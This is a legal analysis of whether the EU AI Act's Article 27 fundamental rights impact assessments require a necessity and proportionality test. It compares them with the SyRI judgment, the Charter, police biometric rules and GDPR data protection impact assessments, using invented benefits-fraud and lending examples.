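# Proportionality balancing in the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments

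## What does Article 27 require, and what is a proportionality test?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices and places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in the areas listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Most of the requirements fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. Article 27 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk system. The FRIA describes whom the system may harm, how, and what the deployer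 will do about it.

The rights are mainly those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, such as privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Most of them are not absolute, so a public authority may interfere with them if it can justify doing so. European courts judge the justification by a proportionality test, which Article 27 does not mention.

### Who must carry out the assessment

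The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* places the duty on public bodies, on private entities that provide public services, and on anyone who deploys a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or one that assesses risks and sets prices in life and health insurance. A commercial bank or insurer must therefore carry out a FRIA for these systems even though it performs no public task.

Public bodies and providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for AI systems in almost every area listed in Annex III. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) lists these areas, which include biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The exception is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in digital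 infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 27 does not cover private employers unless they provide public services. A municipality that screens job applicants with AI must carry out an FRIA, but a supermarket chain using the same high-risk system need not. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the system's provider must still assess risks to fundamental rights under Article 9 of the Act and pass information on to the deployer. That helps, although the provider will often know little about the particular workplace.

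*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. If that is right, a Member State could require its own public bodies to pass a stricter check before they deploy a system.

### The six elements

Article 27(1) lists what the assessment consists of. A municipality that wants software to select benefit files for a fraud check would have to set down:

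- (a) the process in which it will use the software, in line with the purpose the provider intended, for instance who receives the selected files and what happens to them next;
- (b) for how long and how often it will use the software;
- (c) which categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect in this specific context, such as benefit recipients and the members of their households;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system;
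- (e) how it will put human oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions for use;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

Points (a), (b) and (e) require descriptions. The actual assessment is in points (c) and (d), where the deployer must work out who could be harmed and how. Point (f) covers the response after harm has occurred.

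### First use, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on earlier FRIAs or on an impact assessment by the provider. The article does not specify how similar the cases must be. This could matter a good deal, because the same software may be used on very different populations in two cities. The deployer must update the information if it later considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. This depends on the deployer's own judgment, and the article sets no interval for review.

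Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the body that supervises AI systems under the Act) of the results, using a template from the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft of this template in November 2026. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allows a system into use under Article 46(1) before it has passed its conformity assessment.

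Article 27 requires notification but not approval, and it sets no waiting period. Lasek-Markey and Hogan infer that, outside litigation, the market surveillance authorities will judge compliance with the Charter and balance rights against each other. They may well end up in that role, but the article only gives them the assessment results and does not say what they should do with them.

National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 77 of the Act in July 2026 so that such a body may now request documentation from the market surveillance authority where its mandate requires this. The authority must get the documents from the deployer if necessary.

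The consequences of skipping a FRIA are less settled. Before the amendments, Lasek-Markey and Hogan criticised Article 99, which covers penalties, because it has no explicit sanction for breaching Article 27. The amended Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, a term that includes deployers. National law must therefore provide some sanction, though its size may differ between countries.

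### When the duty applies

Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed it because technical standards and guidance were late and Member States had been slow to set up the competent authorities.

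The duty applies later to systems already in use, and may never apply to some of them. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the application date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. A bank that has scored loan applicants with the same system since 2026 would not need to do an FRIA in December 2027, or later, unless the design changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A municipal fraud detection system running in November 2027 could therefore continue for more than two and a half years without an assessment.

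Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this grace period. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market, and later units of the unchanged system may enter service "without any additional obligations". This wording suggests that a company which first installs such a system in 2029 would be exempt from Article 27, but that is not certain because the recital is mainly about providers.

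### The steps of the proportionality test

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets out when a Charter right may lawfully be limited. The limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and it must genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. Courts divide proportionality further, giving six steps in all: basis in law, essence, legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing.

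A basis in law is a rule that people can find and understand, and that is precise enough for them to foresee how it may affect them. A measure that leaves nothing of the right violates its essence and is unlawful, without any weighing of its benefits. The legitimate aim seldom decides a case, because a public body can nearly always name an acceptable one, such as preventing fraud. A measure is suitable if it helps achieve the aim, even if only partly.

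Necessity and balancing are easy to confuse, partly because lawyers often use "necessary" for the whole test. In the narrow sense, a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive alternative would achieve its aim equally well. Balancing means weighing the benefit of the measure against the burden it places on the right.

Suppose a municipality's software combines seventeen kinds of personal data and finds 100 cases of fraud a year. If a version with three kinds of data also finds 100, the larger version is unnecessary. If the smaller version finds only 80, the larger one passes the necessity test, because no less intrusive option works as well. Balancing then means deciding whether the 20 extra cases justify using fourteen more kinds of data about every resident.

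Necessity is largely a factual question, which the municipality can investigate by trying out both versions. The answer also depends on how the municipality describes its aim. If the aim is to find as many cases as possible, hardly any alternative will do equally well, but several might if the aim is to keep fraud below some level. Balancing requires a judgement about how much the aim and the right each matter in the circumstances, which testing the software cannot provide. A measure can pass one step and fail the other. The only tool that catches a rare and minor kind of fraud may be far too intrusive for its benefits, and a tool with large benefits is still unlawful if a less intrusive one would bring the same benefits.

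The amending regulation of 2026 contains a short example of the test. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council justify it by stating that it is prescribed by law, respects the essence of both freedoms and protects the rights of others. They also explain how they kept it narrow. For intimate images, it covers only realistic depictions made without consent, and providers whose systems are not intended for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. This narrow drafting bears mainly on necessity. On the balance itself, they say little more than that the interferences are proportionate.

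### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court (2020) had to reason at greater length in its judgment of 5 February 2020 on SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the Dutch government used to look for fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. A coalition of civil society organisations, supported by the trade union confederation FNV, had sued the State. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, rather than Article 52(1) of the Charter. Article 8 permits an interference that is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims. The two tests are similar, and the court also drew on data protection principles from the Charter and from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. But their vocabulary differs. In the Convention, "necessary"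 covers the need for the measure, the availability of milder means (which Dutch lawyers call subsidiarity) and the fair balance, and the court at one point wrote "proportionate and therefore necessary".

SyRI linked files that municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other bodies already held. It could use seventeen categories of data, including data on work, tax, housing and civic integration. A risk model awarded points for each indicator of possible fraud, and a score above a preset threshold produced a potential hit. Analysts then checked the hit, and a risk report could mark the person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and public prosecutors could receive it on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

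Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about how seriously. The claimants described it as a dragnet that relied on deep learning, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The Hague District Court could not verify the State's account, because the State kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that citizens would not adapt their conduct. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed for it. It also held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though the report had no direct legal effect and did not always lead to an investigation.

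The State got through the early steps of the test. The court left open whether the legislation was accessible and foreseeable enough, and nobody disputed that the economic wellbeing of the country was a legitimate aim. In assessing the need for the measure, the court relied on uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that the SyRI projects had not produced results and that stricter checks at the time of application would solve the real problem. The court answered that the State did not have to prove the system's effectiveness beforehand and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument, which made the suitability requirement easy to meet. The argument for a milder alternative failed because the claimants had not provided the facts to show that checks at application would serve the same aim.

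The Hague District Court found that SyRI failed to strike a fair balance because the safeguards in the legislation were insufficient. These safeguards included a closed list of data categories, pseudonymisation, retention limits and duties of confidentiality. The legislation contained no information on which facts raised a person's risk or how the inspectorate had validated the model, so people could hardly defend themselves against a report. The court also could not rule out discrimination, because the State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts and the system might create links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background.

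The court also counted the amount of data against the State. The list of data categories was closed, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that fell outside it. Each participating body judged only whether its own files were needed for a project, and no independent party examined beforehand whether combining all the files was proportionate to the project's purpose. The State had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's counterpart to the FRIA, for each project, although there had been only five projects since the legislation took effect.

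The court concluded that a secret model without independent review gave insufficient grounds for calling the interference proportionate, and this counted against the party that wanted to interfere. It did not hold that privacy outweighs several hundred million euros of fraud, nor did it reject risk profiling as such. It distinguished the case from earlier Dutch rulings that had accepted the exchange of a limited set of data, with risk profiles based on objective criteria.

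The provisions on SyRI lost their binding effect, but the authorities kept their general power to exchange data. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal and the judgment is final.

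## Does Article 27 require a test of necessity and proportionality?

Article 27, read on its own, does not require a test of necessity and proportionality. A deployer can complete all six elements of the assessment without explaining why it needs the system, whether something less intrusive would do, or whether the benefits justify the effect on people's rights. The article also does not require the deployer to abandon a system if the assessment turns out badly. Any requirement to include a proportionality test in the FRIA would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly the Charter or the Act's rules on biometric identification by the police.

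### What the wording covers

In the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, Article 27 calls for "an assessment consisting of" the six elements. "Consisting of" normally introduces a complete list, whereas "including" would have left room for more. The best support for a wider reading is the requirement that deployers assess "the impact on fundamental rights that the use of such system may produce". One could argue that nobody can assess an impact on a right without asking whether it is justified. But an impact differs from a violation, since software that combines people's files affects their privacy whether or not the city has a good reason to use it.

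Element (d), on specific risks of harm, comes closest to the test. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The deployer therefore has to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the system's benefit does not affect either estimate.

Assessing a risk is different from justifying an interference, because a risk is a possible harm, while an interference is often certain. If a city links the tax and housing files of every benefit recipient, it interferes with their privacy on the first day, even if the software never makes a mistake. Risk management also allows a deployer to reduce a risk and accept what remains, but under a proportionality test the remaining burden on the right must still be justified. A system with small risks can fail that test if it has no real use, and one with serious risks may be justified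 if it helps the police find an abducted child.

The other elements add little. A deployer that describes its process under (a) will usually reveal its aim, but need not defend it.

The Act does mention necessity in other duties of deployers. Under Article 26(10), police who use facial recognition on recorded footage must limit each use to what is "strictly necessary" to investigate a specific offence. Article 26 comes immediately before Article 27, which makes it harder to treat the omission of necessity from Article 27 as an oversight.

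The July 2026 amendments do not appear to have changed this. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "greater allowances" for FRIAs among the reforms, which suggests a lighter duty. Recital 37 of the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the requirements for high-risk systems as a response to risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy, which are separate from the question of whether a city should use AI at all.

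### A city with two ways to find overpayments

An invented example shows what Article 27 leaves out. A city that pays benefits to 20,000 people wants to find overpayments. It could use an AI system or a simple rule that compares reported income with payroll records and needs much less personal data. The city tries both, and caseworkers check every case that either method flags.

| | AI system | Simple rule | Difference |
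|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients flagged | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Overpayments confirmed | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Mistaken flags | 800 | 710 | 90 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 20% | 21% | –1 point |

The city could write a careful FRIA for the AI system that completes all six elements without mentioning the simple rule. The city would explain how caseworkers receive the list (a), that the system runs once a year (b), and that recipients and their households are the people affected (c). Under (d), it could report that the system wrongly flags 4% of all recipients and may flag single parents more often than others. A caseworker would check each flag before the city stopped a payment (e), and a separate office would handle complaints (f).

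A necessity test would compare the two methods. The rule finds ten fewer cases, so it is not equally effective, and the AI system narrowly passes. The city could check whether a slightly looser rule that also flags 1,000 people finds 200 overpayments, which would make the AI system unnecessary. The ten extra cases might also be due to chance. If each flag has a 20% chance of being correct, the number of confirmed cases among 1,000 flags typically varies by about 13 from one trial to the next. The city would have to examine the cases that only one method finds, or repeat the comparison, before relying on the difference.

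If the AI system really is slightly better, the balancing question is whether ten more confirmed overpayments justify ninety more mistaken flags and the use of extra data about all 20,000 recipients. The answer depends partly on facts missing from the table. Ten overpayments of €10,000 matter more than ten of €100. A mistaken flag might mean that a caseworker glances at a file, or that a family goes two months without money for rent. A good FRIA would contain much of the information about the burden on recipients, but Article 27 does not require the city to weigh that burden against the gain.

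The omission could also matter in court. Benefit recipients who wanted to argue for a milder alternative would lack the facts, as the claimants in the SyRI case did. Only the city can run the simple rule on its own files, and Article 27 gives it no reason to.

### The version Parliament wanted

The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a FRIA. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, traces the duty to the text the European Parliament voted on in May 2023 and describes it as building on similar assessments under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Parliament's plenary adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, with the assessment in a new Article 29a that went further than the final Article 27 in several respects.

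| | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Adopted Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
| List of elements | A minimum | "Consisting of" six elements |
| Fundamental rights law | Deployer verifies that the use complies | No such element |
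| Mitigation | Detailed plan for reducing the harms identified | Measures in case the risks materialise |
| If no plan is possible | Deployer must refrain from using the system | No provision |
| Affected groups | Deployer involves their representatives as far as possible, with six weeks to respond; optional for small and medium-sized firms | No duty in the article |

The row on fundamental rights law matters most here. Parliament wanted deployers to verify that their use of the system complied with EU and national law on fundamental rights. A public body could hardly do that without a proportionality test, because Article 52(1) of the Charter is part of that law. Article 29a would therefore have implicitly made the test part of the assessment.

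Even so, Parliament's text did not expressly require a comparison with alternatives. The duty to refrain from using a system also depended on whether the deployer could produce a mitigation plan, and a deployer may have an excellent plan for a disproportionate system. The city in the example could promise to correct every mistaken flag quickly and still have no good reason to prefer the AI system to the rule.

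The adopted text contains neither the verification nor the duty to refrain. This counts against reading a proportionality test into Article 27 but does not settle the matter, since negotiators may drop a clause because they reject it or because they think other law already covers the point. Public bodies must comply with fundamental rights law whether or not they have to verify compliance in a FRIA. The deletion removed their obligation to write down their reasoning before they start.

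The Commission expects more from its own officials. Under its 2010 checklist for legislative proposals, they identify which rights each policy option affects and ask whether any limitation would be necessary and proportionate. They also compare how intrusive the options are before the Commission chooses one. EU lawmakers therefore had a model for assessing necessity and proportionality.

Article 27 has a different origin. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an ethics note for researchers in EU-funded projects, traces the FRIA to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, companies should identify, prevent and mitigate the harm they may do. That is a sensible demand on companies, which, unlike public authorities, do not normally have to justify themselves under Article 52(1). But most of the deployers covered by Article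 27 are public authorities or do similar work, and the law requires more of them than a list of harms and remedies.

### The purpose stated in recital 96

Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it. Recital 96 begins with the aim of "efficiently" ensuring that fundamental rights are protected. On a generous reading, this aim includes protection from disproportionate systems, because a disproportionate system still violates rights even when the violation is well documented.

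The rest of the recital does not support such a strong reading. Its stated aim for the FRIA is to identify the specific risks to the rights of the people affected and the measures to take if those risks materialise. This is close to elements (d) and (f) and does not mention alternatives or benefits. The Court of Justice of the European Union has also held repeatedly that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

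Recital 96 could still bring alternatives into the discussion indirectly. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint about participatory assessments, notes that the recital suggests that deployers involve stakeholders. These may include representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A welfare organisation would quite likely ask the city why it did not use the simple rule. But the recital says only that deployers "could" involve such people, so a city that expects this question can avoid it by not involving them.

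The law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists Recital 93 alongside Article 27. According to the recital, deployers have a critical role because risks can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from its design. The same reasoning would favour having the deployer compare alternatives, since the provider rarely knows what else a particular city could do, but the recital does not call for such a comparison.

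### The Charter and public bodies

For public bodies, the Charter is a much stronger basis for the test. Under Article 51(1), it binds the EU's institutions, and the Member States "only when they are implementing Union law". The Court of Justice reads these words broadly. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), it applied the Charter to Swedish penalties for VAT offences, although Sweden had not adopted them to implement the EU's VAT rules. But a national measure must still have a real connection to EU law. In *Siragusa* (2014), the court held that concerning a closely related subject is not enough.

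A city that uses a high-risk system has duties under the AI Act and usually processes personal data under the GDPR, so the Charter should apply to this use, though it may not apply to the national rule that sets the amount of a benefit. Even where the Charter does not apply, a deployer will seldom be free of human rights obligations, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the basis of the SyRI judgment, binds public authorities.

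The city in the example must therefore be able to justify its AI system, whatever Article 27 requires. Recital 63 of the Act confirms that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. Any use must also comply with the Charter, so a court can still rule against a city that has fully complied with the Act.

It is less clear that the justification has to appear in the FRIA. The Charter prohibits disproportionate interferences, while Article 27 requires a document with particular contents, so a city could breach one and comply with the other. The Charter gives EU courts little reason to add the test to Article 27 as a seventh element. Courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter where the wording allows it, but Article 27 does not conflict with the Charter merely by omitting a test that applies to the city anyway.

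The practical argument is better. A city that may have to defend its choice in court has good reason to compare the alternatives before it buys the system, and the FRIA is an obvious place to record the comparison. Including the test is therefore prudent, but a market surveillance authority could hardly reject a FRIA under Article 27 for omitting it.

### Banks, insurers and other private deployers

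Article 51(1) does not mention private parties, and lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds them. The Court of Justice has applied some Charter rights directly in disputes between private parties. It applied the ban on religious discrimination in *Egenberger* (2018) and the right to paid annual leave in *Bauer* (2018), where it reasoned that Article 51(1) does not systematically exclude applying the Charter in this way. In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), it had refused to do this for workers' right to information and consultation, because that right needs more specific rules to be fully effective.

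For a bank that scores loan applicants, the case for a direct duty is thus strongest where the system discriminates. The bank's privacy and data protection duties come mainly from the GDPR. The test is also harder to apply to private companies. Article 52(1) is written for laws that limit a right in the general interest or to protect others. The bank acts under a contract or its own lending policy, and it can invoke its own Charter right, the freedom to conduct a business. A court would have to weigh that freedom against the applicant's rights, and the bank might win even if a slightly less intrusive scoring method existed.

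Private companies that provide public services fall in between. The more a company acts on behalf of the State, the more reason there is to treat it like the city. Article 27 requires the same six elements from all these deployers, although their duties to justify an interference differ considerably. That difference may be a practical reason for leaving out the proportionality test, but that is little help to the benefit recipient, who faces a public authority.

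### Facial recognition by the police

The Act does connect the FRIA with necessity and proportionality in one area: police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. Article 5 bans this except for three purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects of certain serious crimes, which do not include shoplifting. A national law must also authorise the use.

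Article 5(2) contains something close to a balancing test. The police must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm if they do not use the system and the consequences for people's rights if they do. The use must comply with necessary and proportionate safeguards, including limits on time, place and the people concerned. The police must also complete a FRIA "as provided for in Article 27" before the use can be authorised.

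In February 2025, the European Commission explained in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* how the police should carry out this FRIA. They should distinguish between the person they are looking for, the people in the database and passers-by. They should consider effects on freedom of assembly and expression as well as privacy, because people who know they are being watched may behave differently. They should also assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate, "including the existence or absence of less intrusive alternatives".

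The Commission puts this last assessment in the part on specific risks of harm, which corresponds to Article 27(1)(d). This placement is the best official support for a wider reading of the article. If (d) is broad enough for the police to assess alternatives under it, it is evidently broad enough for a city to do so too.

Article 5(2) requires the police to weigh the consequences, but no similar provision covers software that looks for benefit overpayments, so it remains an open question whether the city must weigh them too. The Commission also states in a footnote that its analysis does not cover high-risk systems in general. The guidelines are not binding, and they are provisional until the high-risk rules apply and the template is ready. The police already need this FRIA because Article 5 has applied since February 2025.

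The police assessment is also only the first of two. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, and may do so only if it is satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission calls this a "double necessity and proportionality assessment". In urgent cases the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data. The FRIA covers the system in general, before its first use, whereas a later request for approval might concern one abducted child, a few streets and the next six hours. Article 27 does not provide for an explicit necessity and proportionality test or an independent decision for the benefits system.

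### The draft template

The AI Office could make the FRIA more demanding in practice through the questions in its template. The European Commission published drafts of the template and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office prepared the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and asked them to express interest by 4 December 2026.

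According to the announcement, the template follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides deployers through the assessment with a series of questions. The notice covers which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The Commission's description of the two documents does not mention the deployer's aim, alternatives, necessity or balancing. This fits the narrow reading of the article, but the description is general, and the template could still include questions on these points, for example under the heading of risks.

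Such questions would have an uncertain legal status. Article 27(5) tells the AI Office to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner", which hardly gives it the power to add a new test. But deployers will have to use the template once it is final. If it asked "Which less intrusive alternatives did you consider?", the invented city would have to write something about its simple rule or explain why it had considered no alternatives. The market surveillance authority, and a court if the case went that far, would then have at least some of the facts needed to judge necessity.

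## How does the assessment relate to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment?

Unlike Article 27, the GDPR expressly requires a proportionality test. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The DPIA must assess "the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations in relation to the purposes" (Article 35(7)(b)). The city that wants to find overpayments would therefore have to explain in its DPIA why it needs extra data about 20,000 recipients when a simple rule finds almost as many cases.

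Most organisations that carry out a FRIA will also need a DPIA. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) cites earlier work that counted 25 high-risk uses in Annex III and found that 22 require a DPIA and the other three may. But many organisations need only a DPIA. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to carry out a FRIA under Article 27, but under the GDPR it will normally have to assess whether the ranking is necessary and proportionate.

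| | DPIA (Articles 35 and 36 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The controller, which decides why and how to process personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Trigger | Processing likely to result in a high risk | First use of a high-risk system in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
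| Rights covered | "Rights and freedoms" of the people whose data the controller processes | Fundamental rights of everyone the use is likely to affect |
| Required content | Description and purposes, necessity and proportionality, risks, measures against them | Six elements, without necessity or proportionality |
| Affected people | Controller seeks their views "where appropriate" | No duty in the article |
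| Authority | Controller must consult it first if a high risk remains; it can restrict or ban the processing | Receives the results; may investigate under its general powers |

### Consulting the authority first

Data protection authorities read Article 36 of the GDPR as requiring a controller to consult them when a DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce to an acceptable level by reasonable means. This reading is in line with the GDPR's recitals. The article's literal wording is broader and covers any processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate the risk, which is nearly everything that needs a DPIA.

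The authority then has eight weeks to respond, and can take six more in complex cases. If it thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, it must give written advice, and it can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. The GDPR does not generally require prior authorisation, although national law may require it for tasks in the public interest.

Article 27 has no equivalent to the GDPR's prior consultation requirement. It only requires deployers to notify the authority, even when they find a serious risk that they cannot reduce. Pandit and Rintamäki describe the FRIA as a process in which deployers "where applicable, obtain authorisation", but Article 27 does not provide for any authorisation.

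The same project may still require prior consultation because of its DPIA, depending largely on how the controller rates the risk. A bank that considers its scoring system high-risk even after taking precautions must consult the data protection authority before starting, while a bank that rates the same system as medium-risk can start without doing so.

### The new wording of Article 27(4) and (5)

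The original Article 27(4) covered cases in which a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27. It required the FRIA to "complement" that DPIA but did not specify what this involved. Pandit and Rintamäki thought this could mean that the deployer either feeds a finished DPIA into the FRIA or carries out both at the same time.

In July 2026, the European Union replaced the paragraph. Where the DPIA already meets an obligation, the deployer "may" now cross-reference the DPIA's relevant sections in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office's template under Article 27(5) must now allow both methods where relevant. The other paragraphs of Article 27 stayed the same.

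The legal change is modest because the condition at the start of Article 27(4) remains. A deployer can refer to its DPIA only for obligations that the DPIA meets. If the DPIA does not discuss discrimination, the deployer must still analyse that risk in the FRIA.

According to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), there was a risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would effectively replace FRIAs. ECNL accepts the final wording and had itself recommended cross-references. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), however, that cross-references could narrow FRIAs to data protection risks. The wording does not permit this, but it could easily happen if nobody checks whether the DPIA contains what the FRIA requires.

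A market surveillance authority may find it hard to check a FRIA full of references without the DPIA, which the new paragraph does not require the deployer to attach. The deployer can avoid this problem by copying the relevant parts of the DPIA into the FRIA. Checking the references is even harder for members of the public, since organisations do not normally publish their DPIAs.

None of the amending regulation's 47 recitals explains the change. Recital 2 refers generally to measures that make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection", which supports a strict reading of the condition in Article 27(4).

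The data protection authorities did not comment on the change either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions, adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) on 20 January 2026. It does not mention Article 27 or the FRIA. This does not imply approval, because they stated that they were not assessing every amendment. They supported a lighter administrative burden only if it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They also wrote before the other institutions had settled their positions. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March and the parliamentary committees adopted their report on 18 March.

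### What a deployer can reuse

Pandit and Rintamäki wanted to know which information an automated tool could carry over from a DPIA to a FRIA. They listed 18 kinds of information that a DPIA needs, such as purposes, retention periods and safeguards, and listed the information that a FRIA needs in six groups. They then compared the two lists under four headings.

The two assessments overlap most in their descriptive parts. A deployer can reuse what its DPIA says about the purpose, the data, the people concerned, the scale of the processing, and any profiling or automated decisions. It must add information about non-personal data and about the AI system's origin, user interface and planned changes. The legal basis for processing personal data belongs only in the DPIA.

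Both assessments require an estimate of each risk's likelihood and severity, so the method is easier to reuse than the results. The measures against those risks overlap only in part. Pandit and Rintamäki found that the GDPR's specific measures concentrate on keeping data confidential, intact and available, whereas the AI Act also covers matters such as human oversight and accuracy. For example, a bank's encryption policy may protect well against a data leak, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses.

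Pandit and Rintamäki made the mapping by comparing legal texts and did not test it on completed assessments. They also filled gaps in Article 27 with provisions addressed mainly to providers, including those on technical documentation. Their list for the FRIA is therefore longer than the one in Article 27 and includes items, such as hardware requirements, that a city could probably leave out.

They take the same approach to necessity and proportionality. They acknowledge that the AI Act does not directly use these terms for the assessment, but argue that they can be applied to the use of an AI system for its intended purpose, which the deployer describes under Article 27(1)(a). On this view, the two assessments overlap wherever the system processes personal data. This is a sensible way to design a tool, but it does not show that Article 27 requires a necessity and proportionality test. The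 purposes may also differ, because the provider defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system, while the controller defines the purposes of processing under the GDPR. A vendor may intend its software to detect irregular benefit payments, and a city may use it to recover €2 million a year. Whether a less intrusive method would be enough depends on which purpose the city uses in its assessment.

Article 27(4) allows cross-references for obligations "laid down in this Article", which do not include a necessity test. The city may include its DPIA's necessity test in the FRIA, but it can also refer only to the DPIA's descriptions and leave the comparison with the simple rule in a document that the market surveillance authority may never see.

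A police DPIA may contain no assessment of necessity or proportionality to carry over into the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27(4) also covers DPIAs under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors. The directive requires a description of the processing, an assessment of its risks and measures against them, but its article on DPIAs does not mention necessity or proportionality. The police must still process personal data lawfully, which requires the processing to be necessary, but they need not set out the reasoning in the DPIA.

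### A lender that can justify its data

Even a careful necessity test in a DPIA can leave the most important question unanswered. Suppose a lender receives applications from 5,000 women and 5,000 men whose finances are otherwise similar. Its AI system uses five years of income records to predict who will repay. In the DPIA, the lender compares this system with a version that uses only current income. It finds that 4% of borrowers default when the system uses the full records and 5% default when it uses only current income. The lender concludes that it needs the full records for its purpose of limiting defaults, and that the lower default rate justifies collecting them.

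The system treats a gap in earnings as a warning sign. More women than men have taken parental leave, and the system refuses 18% of the women and 12% of the men. This may be indirect discrimination, because a neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. EU law allows this only if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the criterion and the means are appropriate and necessary. The DPIA does not address this, because the income records are accurate and relevant and the lender asked only whether it needed them.

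The lender could ignore earnings gaps caused by parental leave. Suppose a trial suggests that it would then refuse 13% of the women, and that defaults would rise to 4.1%. About 250 more women would get a loan, and about 19 more borrowers would default. The lender would have to decide whether avoiding those defaults justifies refusing the 250 women. To identify these gaps, it would need to ask applicants why their earnings stopped, so the version that is fairer to women uses slightly more personal data. A lender that looked only at data protection might reject it for that reason.

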